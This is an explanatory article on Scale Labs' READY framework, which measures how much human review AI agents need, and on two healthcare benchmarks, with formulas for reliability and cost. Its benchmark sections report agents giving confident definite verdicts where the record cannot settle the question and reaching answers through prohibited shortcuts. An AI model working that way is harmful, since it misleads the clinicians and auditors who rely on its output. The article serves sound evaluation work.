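# READY: Scale Labs' benchmark for deploying AI agents in enterprises

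## What READY is and the question it asks

READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) is a framework for finding out how much human review an AI agent needs before an organisation can rely on it for a given kind of work, and what that arrangement costs. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, introduced it in September 2026 together with two healthcare benchmarks. An AI agent here means a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to search records, run calculations and consult documents, and then delivers a finished result.

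*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out READY, a framework for evaluating AI agents together with the staff who oversee them. The question is whether an agent can reach a required level of reliability on one specific type of work, with an amount of human oversight and at a cost that the organisation can accept. Most tests measure how often agents succeed working alone, but organisations rarely use agents that way. Staff review some of the output, correct it or take over the job, and whoever is responsible for the work cares about what the agent and staff get right together.

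### The basic terms

A *workflow* is a type of work that an organisation does repeatedly, such as auditing patient records against a clinical rule. A *case* is one instance of a workflow. In the paper's running example, the task in each case is to determine whether a particular intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of cases and a way of scoring the answers.

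READY tests *agent systems*, each of which is a language model plus the software around it (the harness) that lets it call tools and read the results. Changing the harness can change how the agent investigates a case, so a result for one pairing of model and harness does not carry over to another. *Autonomous accuracy* is the share of cases an agent system gets right with no human involved. Leaderboards usually rank systems by some version of this figure.

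An *oversight policy* is the rule for when a human steps in. The framework allows many kinds, such as having a person approve certain actions before the agent takes them, answer its questions midway, or take over when it gets stuck. The paper's case study uses a much simpler rule. The agent finishes its work and states how confident it is, and a human reviews any answer below a chosen confidence level. Because the reviewer comes in only after the agent has finished, the researchers can run the agent once, save the results, and try any number of confidence levels on them. If people could intervene midway, each policy would change what the agent did next, and the researchers would have to run or simulate every policy separately.

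### Why 80% accuracy settles so little

Suppose an agent gets 80% of cases right on its own. In *Introducing READY*, the post that announced the framework, Xue, Chatrath and Zhu argue that this figure gives an organisation almost no basis for deciding whether to deploy the agent. They would want to know whether the agent signals doubt about the 20% it gets wrong, whether reviewers correct the errors that slip through, and how much the checking costs.

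In a hypothetical comparison, two agents each handle 100 cases and get 80 right. The first is least confident on exactly the 20 cases it gets wrong. The second's stated confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so using it to choose cases for review is no better than choosing them at random. For simplicity, the human reviewer is always right.

| Cases that must be right, out of 100 | Reviews needed if confidence picks out the errors | Reviews needed if confidence is uninformative |
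|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 50 |
| 95 | 15 | 75 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 |

Each review of the second agent's work has only a one-in-five chance of finding an error, so it takes five reviews, on average, to find as many errors as one review finds for the first agent. If a run of the agent costs $1 and a review costs $20, getting 90 cases right costs $300 with the first agent and $1,100 with the second, even though both would score 80% on a leaderboard.

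In the first row, an organisation that needs only 80% can use either agent without any review, so it would gain nothing from better confidence estimates. Whether an agent is ready therefore depends partly on the level the organisation needs, which READY calls the *reliability target*.

Accuracy still matters. An agent that is right on 95% of cases needs no review to meet a 95% target, even if its confidence scores are worthless, while an agent that is right on 80% still needs 15 reviews per 100 cases, even if its confidence scores identify every error. Because real reviewers make mistakes, some targets are out of reach even when a person reviews every case.

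### From test runs to a deployment profile

READY works in three phases. First, the agent system works through a sample of cases, and the testers save its answers, tool calls, retrieved evidence and stated confidence. They then score each case against the workflow's own standard of correct work. Second, they use only some of the cases to search a set of candidate oversight policies for the cheapest one under which agent and reviewers together reach the reliability target. Third, they freeze that policy and test it on cases they did not use to choose it, because a policy tuned to one sample tends to perform better on that sample than on new cases. The agent system qualifies only if the results on these unseen cases show with statistical confidence that agent and reviewers meet the target, so a score just above the target is not enough.

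The organisation has to supply the standard of correct work, the target, the kinds of oversight it would consider, and the cost of a review. If none of the candidate policies reaches the target, the agent cannot do this job at this standard under any of them.

READY produces a *deployment profile*, which states the chosen policy and whether it qualified, the reliability that agent and reviewers achieved together, the share of work that went to humans, the operating cost, any special risks of the workflow, and the assumptions behind these results. In the case study's clinical audits, Anthropic's model Sonnet 5 and a reviewer together qualify at a target of 76% when 29.6% of cases go to the reviewer, whom the researchers assume to be right nine times in ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, almost exactly as accurate on its own, needed to send 39.2% of cases to the reviewer.

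Chatrath and colleagues keep the measured part of a profile separate from the assumed part, so some updates don't require running the agent again. A hospital that raises its target, or finds that its reviewers cost more than it thought, can recompute the profile from the saved runs. If it changes its definition of correct work, it can rescore those runs, provided they contain everything needed to apply the new definition. If it changes the model, the harness or the tools, or starts to see a different mix of patients, it has to run the agent again and put it through the whole procedure as a new candidate. This is the most expensive kind of update, and an organisation would need it often because model versions change every few months.

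### The release and what has followed

Scale Labs announced READY on 3 September 2026 and lists the paper with the next day's date. The suite launched with two benchmarks. CliniCARE-Bench, which Scale Labs had published two weeks earlier, has 750 clinical audit cases based on hospital records. PSEBench covers the triage of patient-safety events and has 5,074 cases, according to Scale Labs. The paper's case study tests 16 agent systems on CliniCARE-Bench only.

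Xue and colleagues promised benchmarks for other industries, including financial services, and asked domain experts to write the tasks. On 22 October, Scale Labs' public leaderboards had no READY ranking, and their finance ranking came from a separate test, the Professional Reasoning Benchmark. In November, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) presented 1,860 legal scenarios under Singapore law as the first product of a collaboration with the country's media and technology regulator. Neither the finance test nor the legal one is the promised addition to READY. The lack of a READY leaderboard is less surprising, since a single ranking would be an odd fit for a method whose result depends on each organisation's target and costs.

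The post and the paper both call the testbed open, which in the paper mostly means open to contributions. Anyone can propose a new workflow by supplying the cases, the scoring rules, and a split between cases for choosing a policy and cases for testing it. An independent reviewer then checks, among other things, that the cases represent real work of the stated kind and that the agent cannot access the hidden answers. Companies may use the same procedure internally without publishing their data. The testbed runs agents and logs their actions using *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for evaluating language models.

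The launch post links to the paper, the two benchmarks and Inspect, but not to a repository for READY's own code. Scale Labs' page for Chatrath and colleagues' paper has no code link either. An outside team could rebuild the calculations from the formulas in the paper, but it would also need each system's case-by-case results to reproduce the published figures.

### Scale AI and its interest in the subject

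Scale AI, based in San Francisco, built its business on preparing training data for AI developers and now also sells AI applications to companies and governments. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that the applications business was on track to overtake the data business within 18 months. Scale's customers include Mayo Clinic, the accounting firm EY and the US Department of War, according to *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026). Meta is also a customer and holds a 49% non-voting stake, which it bought for $14.3 billion in a deal that valued Scale at $29 billion. Scale's co-founder and chair, Alexandr Wang, is Meta's chief AI officer.

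In *Introducing Scale Labs*, Liu (2026) announced Scale Labs in March as an expansion of the company's Safety, Evaluation and Alignment Lab, which dates from 2023. Liu named enterprise deployment as one of Scale Labs' research areas and described Scale as the operator of "the industry's largest human evaluation infrastructure".

Scale therefore stands to gain if the companies it sells to come to believe that leaderboard scores are not enough and that they need tests built around their own workflows, with experts to write the cases and people to review the output. It also evaluates models from Meta, its part-owner, alongside those of Meta's competitors. These interests are a good reason to check the paper's arithmetic, and the paper includes enough numbers to check much of it.

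### How much companies let agents do unreviewed

There is some evidence of demand from outside Scale. In July and August 2026, the technology news outlet VentureBeat asked companies whether they let agents change production systems, the live software that a business runs on, after automated tests but without human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the results for respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents. The share that already allowed this for some changes, or were building towards it within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. In August, 32% already allowed it and 24% were working towards it. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

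Of the respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or language-model feature had passed automated tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. Even so, use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys.

The drop from 75% to 56% is weak evidence of a trend. Of August's 140 respondents, 16% worked at organisations without autonomous agents, so the 56% is based on fewer than 120 people. They were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. July's respondents were a separate group, with a smaller share of people who make the final decision on AI purchases. Among these decision-makers the figure also fell, from 88% to 61%, so the different makeup of the two groups does not fully explain the drop. But two self-selected samples a month apart cannot show that companies in general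 changed their minds. Pushing code to a live system also differs from auditing a patient's record.

The August answers are more useful as a snapshot. A large share of the companies that use agents keep a person in the approval chain and plan to continue. When asked which investment in reliability would grow most over the next year, respondents chose human review most often, at 30%, narrowly ahead of tools for monitoring live systems.

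## What counts as correct work in the two healthcare benchmarks

READY defines correct work for each workflow with an *evaluator* and a *success rule*. The evaluator g takes the saved record Z of a run and produces several measurements q = g(Z), such as whether the final answer is right, whether the cited evidence supports it, and whether the agent took the required steps. The success rule φ turns those measurements into a single result u = φ(q), which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

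Reliability is the share of cases that succeed in this sense, so changing the rule for success can change every figure in a deployment profile even if the agent's work stays the same. *READY or Not* gives an example of a strict rule for clinical audits, under which a run succeeds only if the verdict is correct and the investigation has no disqualifying process defect. The paper's main results use a looser rule that checks only the verdict.

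### Auditing real hospital records

The benchmark behind those results, *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), comes from an overlapping team. It tests agents on retrospective clinical audit, which means reviewing a patient's record to settle a question about their care. Clinicians developed 25 *scenarios*, each a reusable audit question with rules for answering it, on topics including sepsis treatment, stroke response times, blood transfusions and end-of-life care. The researchers applied each scenario to 30 patients, for a total of 750 cases.

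The records come from MIMIC-IV, a de-identified research database from one large academic medical centre. The database covers 364,627 patients and includes laboratory results, drug orders, discharge summaries and radiology reports. An agent receives only the question and the patient's identifiers, and has to find the evidence itself. Its tools retrieve one patient's records by type, with a limited database query as a fallback. It can also run calculations and search a fixed collection of clinical guidelines and policies. All 750 cases share this collection, so the agent has to work out which documents apply. It has no access to the web.

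The agent then gives one of four verdicts. *Yes* and *No* are definite answers. *Indeterminate: Lack of Data* means the record is missing evidence the audit needs. *Indeterminate: Medically Ambiguous* means the evidence is there but supports more than one defensible reading. An agent that confuses the two indeterminate verdicts gets no partial credit.

A correct indeterminate verdict counts as a success. In the case study, human review depends only on the agent's stated confidence, not on the verdict. If an agent is 95% confident that the record lacks the necessary data, the oversight policy may accept its indeterminate verdict without review.

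Of the 750 reference verdicts, 352 are Yes, 248 are No, 123 are Lack of Data and 27 are Medically Ambiguous. An agent that always answered Yes would score 46.9%, which is a useful baseline for the accuracy figures.

### The kidney-injury audit, step by step

The READY paper's running example, kidney injury after a CT scan, is one of the 25 scenarios. The evidence is creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so a rising level suggests that the kidneys are failing. The agent has to:

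1. Find the scan and establish when it took place, which can be well after the doctor ordered it.
2. Set a baseline. This is the patient's lowest creatinine from 3 to 12 months before admission or, failing that, the value at admission. If neither exists and the patient has documented chronic kidney disease, the agent estimates a baseline with a standard formula.
3. Find every creatinine reading in the 48 hours after the scan.
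4. Check whether any reading is at least 0.3 mg/dL above the baseline, or at least 1.5 times the baseline. These thresholds come from KDIGO, an international body that writes kidney guidelines.
5. Check whether the patient is on long-term dialysis or has end-stage kidney disease, in which case the thresholds don't apply.
6. Give a verdict and cite the records behind it, without claiming that the scan caused the injury.

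For a hypothetical patient with a steady baseline of 1.0 mg/dL, the threshold is 1.3, and the verdicts work out as follows.

| Creatinine in the 48 hours after the scan | Correct verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, then 1.4 | Yes | The second reading passes the threshold |
| 1.1, then 1.2 | No | Two readings, both below the threshold |
| 1.1 only | Lack of Data | One reading could have missed the peak |
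| 1.1, then 1.4, on long-term dialysis | Medically Ambiguous | Creatinine no longer reflects the patient's own kidney function |

An agent that stops at the first reading gets the first patient wrong, and one that counts 48 hours from the order instead of the scan may check the wrong readings.

The third row shows a difficulty with the scoring. One high reading is enough for a Yes, but a No requires at least two readings. This requirement is in the full criteria, which the researchers used to produce the reference verdicts, but not in the question given to the agents, as printed in the paper. An agent that finds a single normal reading and answers No has arguably been careless, but it has also broken a rule that the question didn't state. The published criteria also leave some patients without a verdict. They rule out a No for anyone with stage 4 chronic kidney disease, but a stage 4 patient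 who is not on dialysis and whose creatinine stays flat doesn't fit any of the other three verdicts.

Results also depend heavily on the workflow chosen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got 28 of this scenario's 30 kidney cases right, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, got 18. Over all 750 cases, DeepSeek was slightly ahead, 68.7% to 66.8%. This pair is an extreme example and 30 cases is a small sample, but average accuracy across the 16 systems also varies by scenario, from 37% on pneumonia severity to 92% on end-of-life care. The READY case study pools all 25 scenarios and treats "clinical audit" as one workflow, so a hospital that wanted an agent only for kidney audits would learn little from the pooled figure.

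### A patient whose record could not settle the question

In another scenario, the agent looks for the trigger of hepatic encephalopathy, a state of confusion caused by toxins that a damaged liver has failed to remove from the blood. Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe a patient with cirrhosis who had stopped taking the medication that clears the toxins, and who arrived with abnormal electrolytes and injured kidneys. The agents found all three of these plausible triggers.

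But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen. When someone with cirrhosis becomes confused, doctors need to sample that fluid with a needle, because an infection there is the most dangerous possible trigger of the confusion. Nobody took a sample during this admission, so no one can confirm or rule out an infection from the record, and the reference verdict is Lack of Data.

Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite verdict anyway, 12 Yes and one No, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Seven of the 13 asserted that the fluid was not infected, based on tests such as blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray. The scenario explicitly prohibited that inference.

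The one system that answered No, GPT-5.6 Sol, had pointed out that an important candidate had not been investigated, but it still gave a definite answer. The three systems with the correct verdict, DeepSeek V4 Pro (0% stated confidence), GLM 5.2 (95%) and Qwen 3.7 Plus (50%), did none of the things the scenario required of a sound investigation. All three would pass even the stricter success rule, because it excludes runs that take prohibited shortcuts but not runs that skip required steps.

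Yes is a fair answer if the question is only whether the record contains a trigger. It is wrong here because the scenario also requires that someone checked the main candidates. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered Yes as test subjects. They were also two of the three models that produced the reference verdicts, and in that role they had the full criteria. Unless this was one of the few cases that clinicians decided, at least one of the two must have voted for Lack of Data. The switch may be due to chance variation between runs, or to the criteria they lacked as test subjects. Some of the errors the benchmark counts could therefore disappear if an organisation gave its agents its complete audit rules.

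### Where the reference verdicts come from

Chatrath and colleagues used three agent systems to judge the cases, because having clinicians audit all 750 records would have been slow and expensive. They gave every case, with the full criteria, to Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The majority verdict became the reference. The three systems agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183. Clinicians decided the remaining 11, on which the systems gave three different verdicts.

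The researchers then compared 75 sampled cases, three from each scenario, with clinicians' judgment. Five had no majority verdict to compare. On the other 70, the clinician agreed with the reference 64 times, or 91%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.87, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It is calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), and chance alone would have produced agreement on about a third of these cases.

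The clinician agreed with the three models in all 46 cases where they had been unanimous. In the 24 cases where they had split, the clinician sided with the majority in 18 and with the dissenting model in six.

In a further check, two clinicians judged the same 25 cases and agreed on 80% of them (kappa of 0.69). The reference verdicts agreed more closely with each clinician (kappas of 0.87 and 0.81) than the clinicians did with each other. Because the clinicians disagreed on 20% of these cases, no agent could have matched both of them on more than 80%.

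The main weakness is that the clinicians did not search the patient's record themselves. They read the three models' reports, shuffled and without the models' names. This blinding prevented reviewers from favouring a particular company's model, but they still saw all three verdicts and the evidence behind them. If all three models had overlooked the same laboratory result, the clinician would have had no way of noticing. The perfect score on unanimous cases is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the paper acknowledges that the review is "not truly independent". The researchers chose this design so that the clinicians would spend their time on medical judgment instead of data retrieval.

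The reference models also overlap heavily with the systems being tested. Two of them, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are among the 16 systems tested, and the third, Opus 4.8, belongs to the same family as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which were also tested. In all, ten of the 16 systems share a family with a reference model. The researchers respond that GPT-5.5 had only one of three votes and that its vote made no difference in the 556 unanimous cases. This addresses concerns about one model's quirks, but not about mistakes that all three share. The results do suggest that the overlap is not a decisive advantage. GPT-5.5 came first, but GLM 5.2, which doesn't share a family with any reference model, came fourth.

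### What wrong labels do to measured reliability

A wrong reference verdict can push an agent's score in either direction. The agent loses credit if it gives the right answer and the label is wrong, and gains undeserved credit if it makes the same mistake as the label. So:

measured accuracy − true accuracy = (share of cases where the agent repeats a wrong label) − (share of cases where the agent is right and the label is wrong)

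The clinicians' review suggests that roughly 46 of the 750 labels, or 6%, are wrong. This estimate assumes that a quarter of the 183 split decisions are wrong, as in the sample, and that the unanimous labels are all correct. Because the sample had only 24 cases, the number could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 85, and any mistakes in the unanimous labels would add to it.

Suppose 46 labels are wrong, and an agent repeats the wrong label on 30 of these cases and gives the right answer on 10. Its measured accuracy would be too high by 20 cases in 750, or 2.7 percentage points. An agent with the opposite pattern would score 2.7 points too low. Adjacent systems in the accuracy ranking are at most 2.0 points apart, so errors of this size could change their order. The ten systems related to the reference models seem more likely to repeat those models' mistakes, which would bias the results in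 their favour over the six open-weight systems.

The same errors affect READY's reliability figures for the cases that the agent handles without review. READY's statistical test accounts for chance in which cases were sampled, but not for errors in the labels. Better labels might therefore change the result for a system that qualifies or fails by only one or two points.

Outside researchers can examine at least part of this themselves. The August post links to the benchmark's code, and the team planned to release the patient-linked files separately under MIMIC-IV's access rules.

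### Correct verdicts reached by prohibited shortcuts

For each scenario, clinicians also listed what a sound investigation must and must not do. The prohibitions include inferring a diagnosis from a billing or administrative code alone, treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure, and claiming a cause that the record doesn't support. A violation of any prohibition is a *process defect*. A language model checks for defects by reading the agent's report and the log of its tool calls, but not its private reasoning.

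READY reports at least one defect in 21.9% of the 12,000 runs (16 systems on 750 cases each). The rate ranges from 12.7% for GPT-5.5 to 30.0% for Kimi K2.7 Code. Counting only defect-free runs as correct lowers accuracy by a smaller amount, between 4.8 and 14.8 points, because many of the runs with defects also had the wrong verdict and would have failed anyway.

| System | Correct verdict | Correct verdict and no defect |
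|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% |
| Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 65.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 73.6% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3% | 53.1% |

GPT-5.5 is the most accurate system and Qwen 3.7 Plus the least. Gemini 3.1 Pro loses the most accuracy under the stricter rule, because one in five of its correct verdicts has a defect in the work behind it, compared with one in sixteen for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol score about the same on verdicts alone but almost ten points apart under the stricter rule, a gap that matters to an organisation that has to defend its audits to a regulator. The stricter rule also means more human review, and much more for some systems.

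On average, the 16 systems reach the correct verdict in 70.7% of runs, and 9.6% of all runs reach it but contain a defect. Combining figures from the two papers shows that about 14% of correct runs contain a defect, compared with about 42% of incorrect ones. Runs that contain prohibited shortcuts are thus much more likely to end in the wrong verdict. An automatic check for shortcuts might help decide which cases a human should review, though the case study doesn't try this.

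The defect counts depend on the model that does the checking, again GPT-5.5, which also has the fewest defects of the 16. To test the grading, the researchers had five models grade every run. The five gave statistically interchangeable overall scores, which is evidence against strong favouritism, but they disagreed on about 16% of the individual criteria. An independent expert audit had also found the most disputed criteria to be underspecified.

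### Do the agents really abstain too little?

The CliniCARE paper reports that every system "under-abstains", meaning that it is too reluctant to give an indeterminate verdict. *Over-commitment*, the share of indeterminate cases in which the agent gives a definite verdict, ranges from 21.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 55.3% for MiniMax M3. *Over-abstention*, the share of definite cases in which the agent gives an indeterminate verdict, ranges from 7.3% to 16.5% and is lower than over-commitment for all 16 systems.

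These rates have different denominators, because 150 cases are indeterminate and 600 are definite. Opus 5 over-committed on 32.0% of the indeterminate cases (48) and over-abstained on 10.5% of the definite ones (63), so it gave 165 indeterminate verdicts in all, compared with 150 in the reference. By the same calculation, seven of the 16 systems gave more indeterminate verdicts than the reference, and nine gave fewer.

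The researchers point out that over-commitment is also the higher of the two rates in a subset of 148 cases with a larger share of indeterminate ones. In that subset, every system abstains too rarely. Whether agents abstain too often or too rarely therefore depends on how many of an organisation's cases are indeterminate. With either mix, the agents are poor at identifying those cases. On the full benchmark, Lack of Data answers were right 46% to 67% of the time, depending on the system, and Medically Ambiguous answers were right 26% to 65% of the time.

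### PSEBench: must the hospital report this event?

When something goes wrong with a patient's care, hospital staff write a report, and safety experts read it to decide whether the law requires the hospital to notify the state. The second benchmark, *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026), tests language models on this decision under Minnesota's list of 29 reportable adverse health events. The possible verdicts are *Reportable*, *Non-Reportable* and *Uncertain*. The researchers came from Emory University, Scale AI, the Mayo Clinic and Vanderbilt University.

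CliniCARE-Bench starts from real records, for which the correct verdicts had to be found, while PSEBench starts from verdicts and constructs cases to fit them. PSEBench divides the policy into *clause cards*, each covering a set of situations that share a verdict for the same legal reasons. A card lists the conditions that decide the verdict, the concrete facts a case must contain, and the policy passages that apply. A language model drafted the cards, and humans audited and corrected them.

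To make a case, a language model fills in a card's facts, using a real incident report from Japan for realistic detail. An automatic check confirms that the facts still satisfy the card's conditions. The model then writes the story, and a second check extracts the facts from the text to confirm that none are missing or changed. About 90% to 95% of attempts passed, depending on the type of case.

The result is 5,074 cases of three types:

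- 3,455 complete cases, from 146 clause cards, contain everything needed for a definite verdict.
- 1,362 cases leave out a decisive fact. The model being tested can ask for it, and a second model that knows the facts will answer.
- 257 cases, from 11 further cards, contain all the facts but fall into a gap or contradiction in the policy, so the right verdict is Uncertain.

Two patient-safety experts reviewed 90 of the cases together and agreed with the intended label on 87. This agreement is higher than in CliniCARE-Bench, as one would expect when the label is chosen before the case is created. But each card produced up to 25 complete cases, so a mistake in one card would mislabel every case made from it, and the 5,074 cases provide much less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

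Han and colleagues tested 15 models, and the table gives some of their results. F1 combines the share of relevant cases a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Detecting missing facts (F1) | Detecting gaps in the policy (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.3% | 88.2 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.3% | 83.4 | 57.1 |
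| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 77.7 | 12.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79.0% | 36.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 46.7 | 10.5 |

GPT-5 gives the right verdict nine times in ten but almost never recognises when the policy has no clear answer. Only 5% of the cases are unclear in this way, so a model that never answered Uncertain could still score 95%. A hospital that worried most about unclear cases would need a success rule that gives them more weight, or a separate limit on how often the model misses them.

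Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 score about 20 points higher on PSEBench than on CliniCARE-Bench. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but one likely reason is that a model in PSEBench reads a short account and can ask for missing information, while an agent in CliniCARE-Bench has to find the evidence in a patient's entire record.

The READY paper contains no deployment profile for PSEBench, and Scale Labs' *PSEBench* page had none on the day of READY's launch. Producing one would take more than rerunning the calculation, because PSEBench requires a model to give a verdict, the relevant clause, the legal basis and a rationale, but not a confidence level. In the clinical-audit study, the confidence level decides whether a case goes to a reviewer.

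## How READY calculates reliability and cost for an agent with a human reviewer

In the clinical-audit study, the organisation either accepts an agent's finished answer as it stands or sends it to a reviewer. To find the reliability of the whole arrangement, Chatrath and colleagues add up the correct work from both routes, using three quantities:

- c is the share of answers that the organisation accepts without review, so the review rate is 1 − c.
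- a is the agent's accuracy on those accepted answers.
- a_h is the reviewer success rate, the probability that a case sent to a reviewer ends up right. The study assumes it is 0.90.

Of all cases, a share c·a skip review and are right, and a share (1 − c)·a_h go to review and end up right. Reliability is the sum:

R = c·a + (1 − c)·a_h

The confidence threshold determines both c and a. With a higher threshold, fewer answers skip review, and those that do should be more accurate, provided the agent tends to be more confident when it is right.

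The published figures for Sonnet 5 illustrate the formula. In the half of the study's cases reserved for testing, 264 of the model's 375 answers skipped review (c = 0.704), and about 221 of those were right (a = 0.837). The other 111 went to the reviewer, who would get 99.9 of them right at the assumed rate. That gives 320.9 correct answers out of 375, or 85.6%.

A rearranged version makes it easier to see what review contributes. If a₀ is the agent's autonomous accuracy and a_r is its accuracy on the cases that go to review, then a₀ = c·a + (1 − c)·a_r. Subtracting this from the first formula gives:

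R = a₀ + (1 − c)(a_h − a_r)

The gain from review equals the share of cases reviewed multiplied by how much better the reviewer does on them than the agent did. Review therefore adds little when the agent sends mostly correct work to its reviewers.

### An invented example

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, two agents each work through 1,000 cases and get 800 right. For each agent, the organisation accepts the 700 most confident answers and sends the other 300 to reviewers, who are right 90% of the time. Agent A is right on 630 of its accepted answers and Agent B on 574. A run of either agent costs $1 and a review costs $25. The last column shows what happens if reviewers check every answer.

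| | Agent A | Agent B | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that are right | 630 of 700 | 574 of 700 | none accepted |
| Reviewed cases that end up right | 270 of 300 | 270 of 300 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Reliability | 90.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% |
| Cost of agent runs | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of reviews | $7,500 | $7,500 | $25,000 |
| Total cost | $8,500 | $8,500 | $26,000 |

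Agent A with 300 reviews is as reliable as a review of every case and costs a third as much. Agent B costs the same as Agent A but gets 56 fewer cases right.

The difference comes from the cases the reviewers see. Agent A's 300 cases contain 130 errors, compared with 74 in Agent B's. If the reviewers are right 90% of the time, whether or not the agent was, they fix 117 of Agent A's errors and wrongly change 17 of its 170 correct answers, a net gain of 100. With Agent B, they fix about 67 errors and wrongly change about 23 correct answers, a net gain of 44. Each additional correct case therefore costs $75 in reviews with Agent A and $170 with Agent B.

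If the organisation requires 90%, the Agent B answers that skip review must be at least 90% accurate, because reviewers are right only 90% of the time and can't make up for a shortfall. Agent B would need a smaller group of highly confident answers that meets this standard. If no such group exists, the organisation has to review everything, and the agent saves it no reviews.

### What goes into the cost

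The cost per case in the table follows a second formula:

C = k_m + k_h(1 − c)

Here k_m is the average cost of running the agent on a case and k_h is the cost of a review. The organisation pays k_m for every case, including those sent for review, because the agent works on each case before a reviewer sees it. In the example, C = 1 + 25 × 0.3 = $8.50.

Using a single price per review is a simplification, because some audits take much longer to check than others, and the cases on which an agent is least confident may well be the slow ones. When an organisation knows what each review costs, READY uses those costs instead of an average.

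The cost of producing the routing signal also belongs in k_m. For example, an organisation might run the agent five times on each case and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of uncertainty. At the prices above, this adds $4 per case, so it saves money only if it cuts the review rate by more than 16 percentage points.

The formula leaves out the cost of wrong answers that get through. The reliability target has to account for that cost instead, so the organisation has to decide how many errors it can accept.

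### Finding the cheapest policy

Once an organisation sets a reliability target Y, READY looks for the threshold with the lowest C among those where R is at least Y. The next table extends the invented example with more candidate thresholds for Agent A.

| Answers accepted | Right among them | Reliability | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 80.0% | $1.00 |
| 900 | 756 (84%) | 84.6% | $3.50 |
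| 700 | 630 (90%) | 90.0% | $8.50 |
| 500 | 475 (95%) | 92.5% | $13.50 |
| 300 | 291 (97%) | 92.1% | $18.50 |
| 0 | none | 90.0% | $26.00 |

For a target of 80%, the cheapest policy is to accept every answer. For 85%, accepting 900 answers falls just short, so the organisation has to move to the next threshold, which costs more than twice as much and reaches 90%. No threshold reaches 95%.

In this example, more review eventually lowers reliability. Between the fourth and fifth rows, the organisation sends 200 more answers to reviewers. Agent A got 184 of these right (92%), but the reviewers get only 180 right (90%). Reliability doesn't fall this way in the case study, because the accepted answers were less accurate than the assumed reviewer at every threshold.

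The table also shows the cost of a higher target. Going from 900 accepted answers to 700 costs another $5,000 per 1,000 cases and produces 54 more correct answers, at about $93 each. Going from 700 to 500 costs the same but adds only 25, at $200 each. An organisation that knows roughly what an error costs could use figures like these to choose its target, instead of picking a round number in advance.

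METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a similar measure, the least an agent working alone must spend to reach a fixed score. Like READY's measure, it has no finite value when the agent can't reach the score. READY's measure also includes the cost of human work.

In practice, READY has to estimate R from the *development cases*, and it saves the *held-out cases* for the final test.

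### When some failures are much worse than others

R counts all failures equally. This is reasonable if every wrong audit causes about the same trouble, but not if most errors are minor and a few are disastrous. For workflows with such uneven errors, READY allows a second requirement that limits severe failures. The organisation assigns a loss to each possible failure and sets the largest risk it will tolerate.

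One way to measure this risk is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two agents with reviewers each handle 100 cases and fail on 10.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 90% | 90% |
| Loss from the 10 failures | $1,000 each | nine at $100, one at $9,100 |
| Average loss over all 100 cases | $100 | $100 |
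| Average loss over the worst 5 cases | $1,000 | $1,900 |

The last row is the CVaR at the 95% level. For the second agent, it is ($9,100 + 4 × $100) / 5 = $1,900. An organisation with a CVaR limit of $1,500 would accept the first agent and reject the second, although they have the same reliability and average loss.

Chatrath and colleagues calculate CVaR with an equivalent formula that also works when the worst 5% is not a whole number of cases:

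CVaR = the minimum over η of [η + average of max(L − η, 0) / (1 − α)]

L is the loss on a case, α is the level (here 0.95), and η is an adjustable cut-off. With η = $100, only the $9,100 failure exceeds the cut-off, by $9,000. That excess averages $90 over the 100 cases, so the result is $100 + $90 / (1 − 0.95) = $1,900.

Passing requires an upper confidence bound on CVaR that is within the limit, so a CVaR below the limit in one sample is not enough. To calculate the bound, the paper's procedure draws many new samples at random from the held-out cases, with repeats allowed, recalculates CVaR for each, and takes a high value from the resulting spread.

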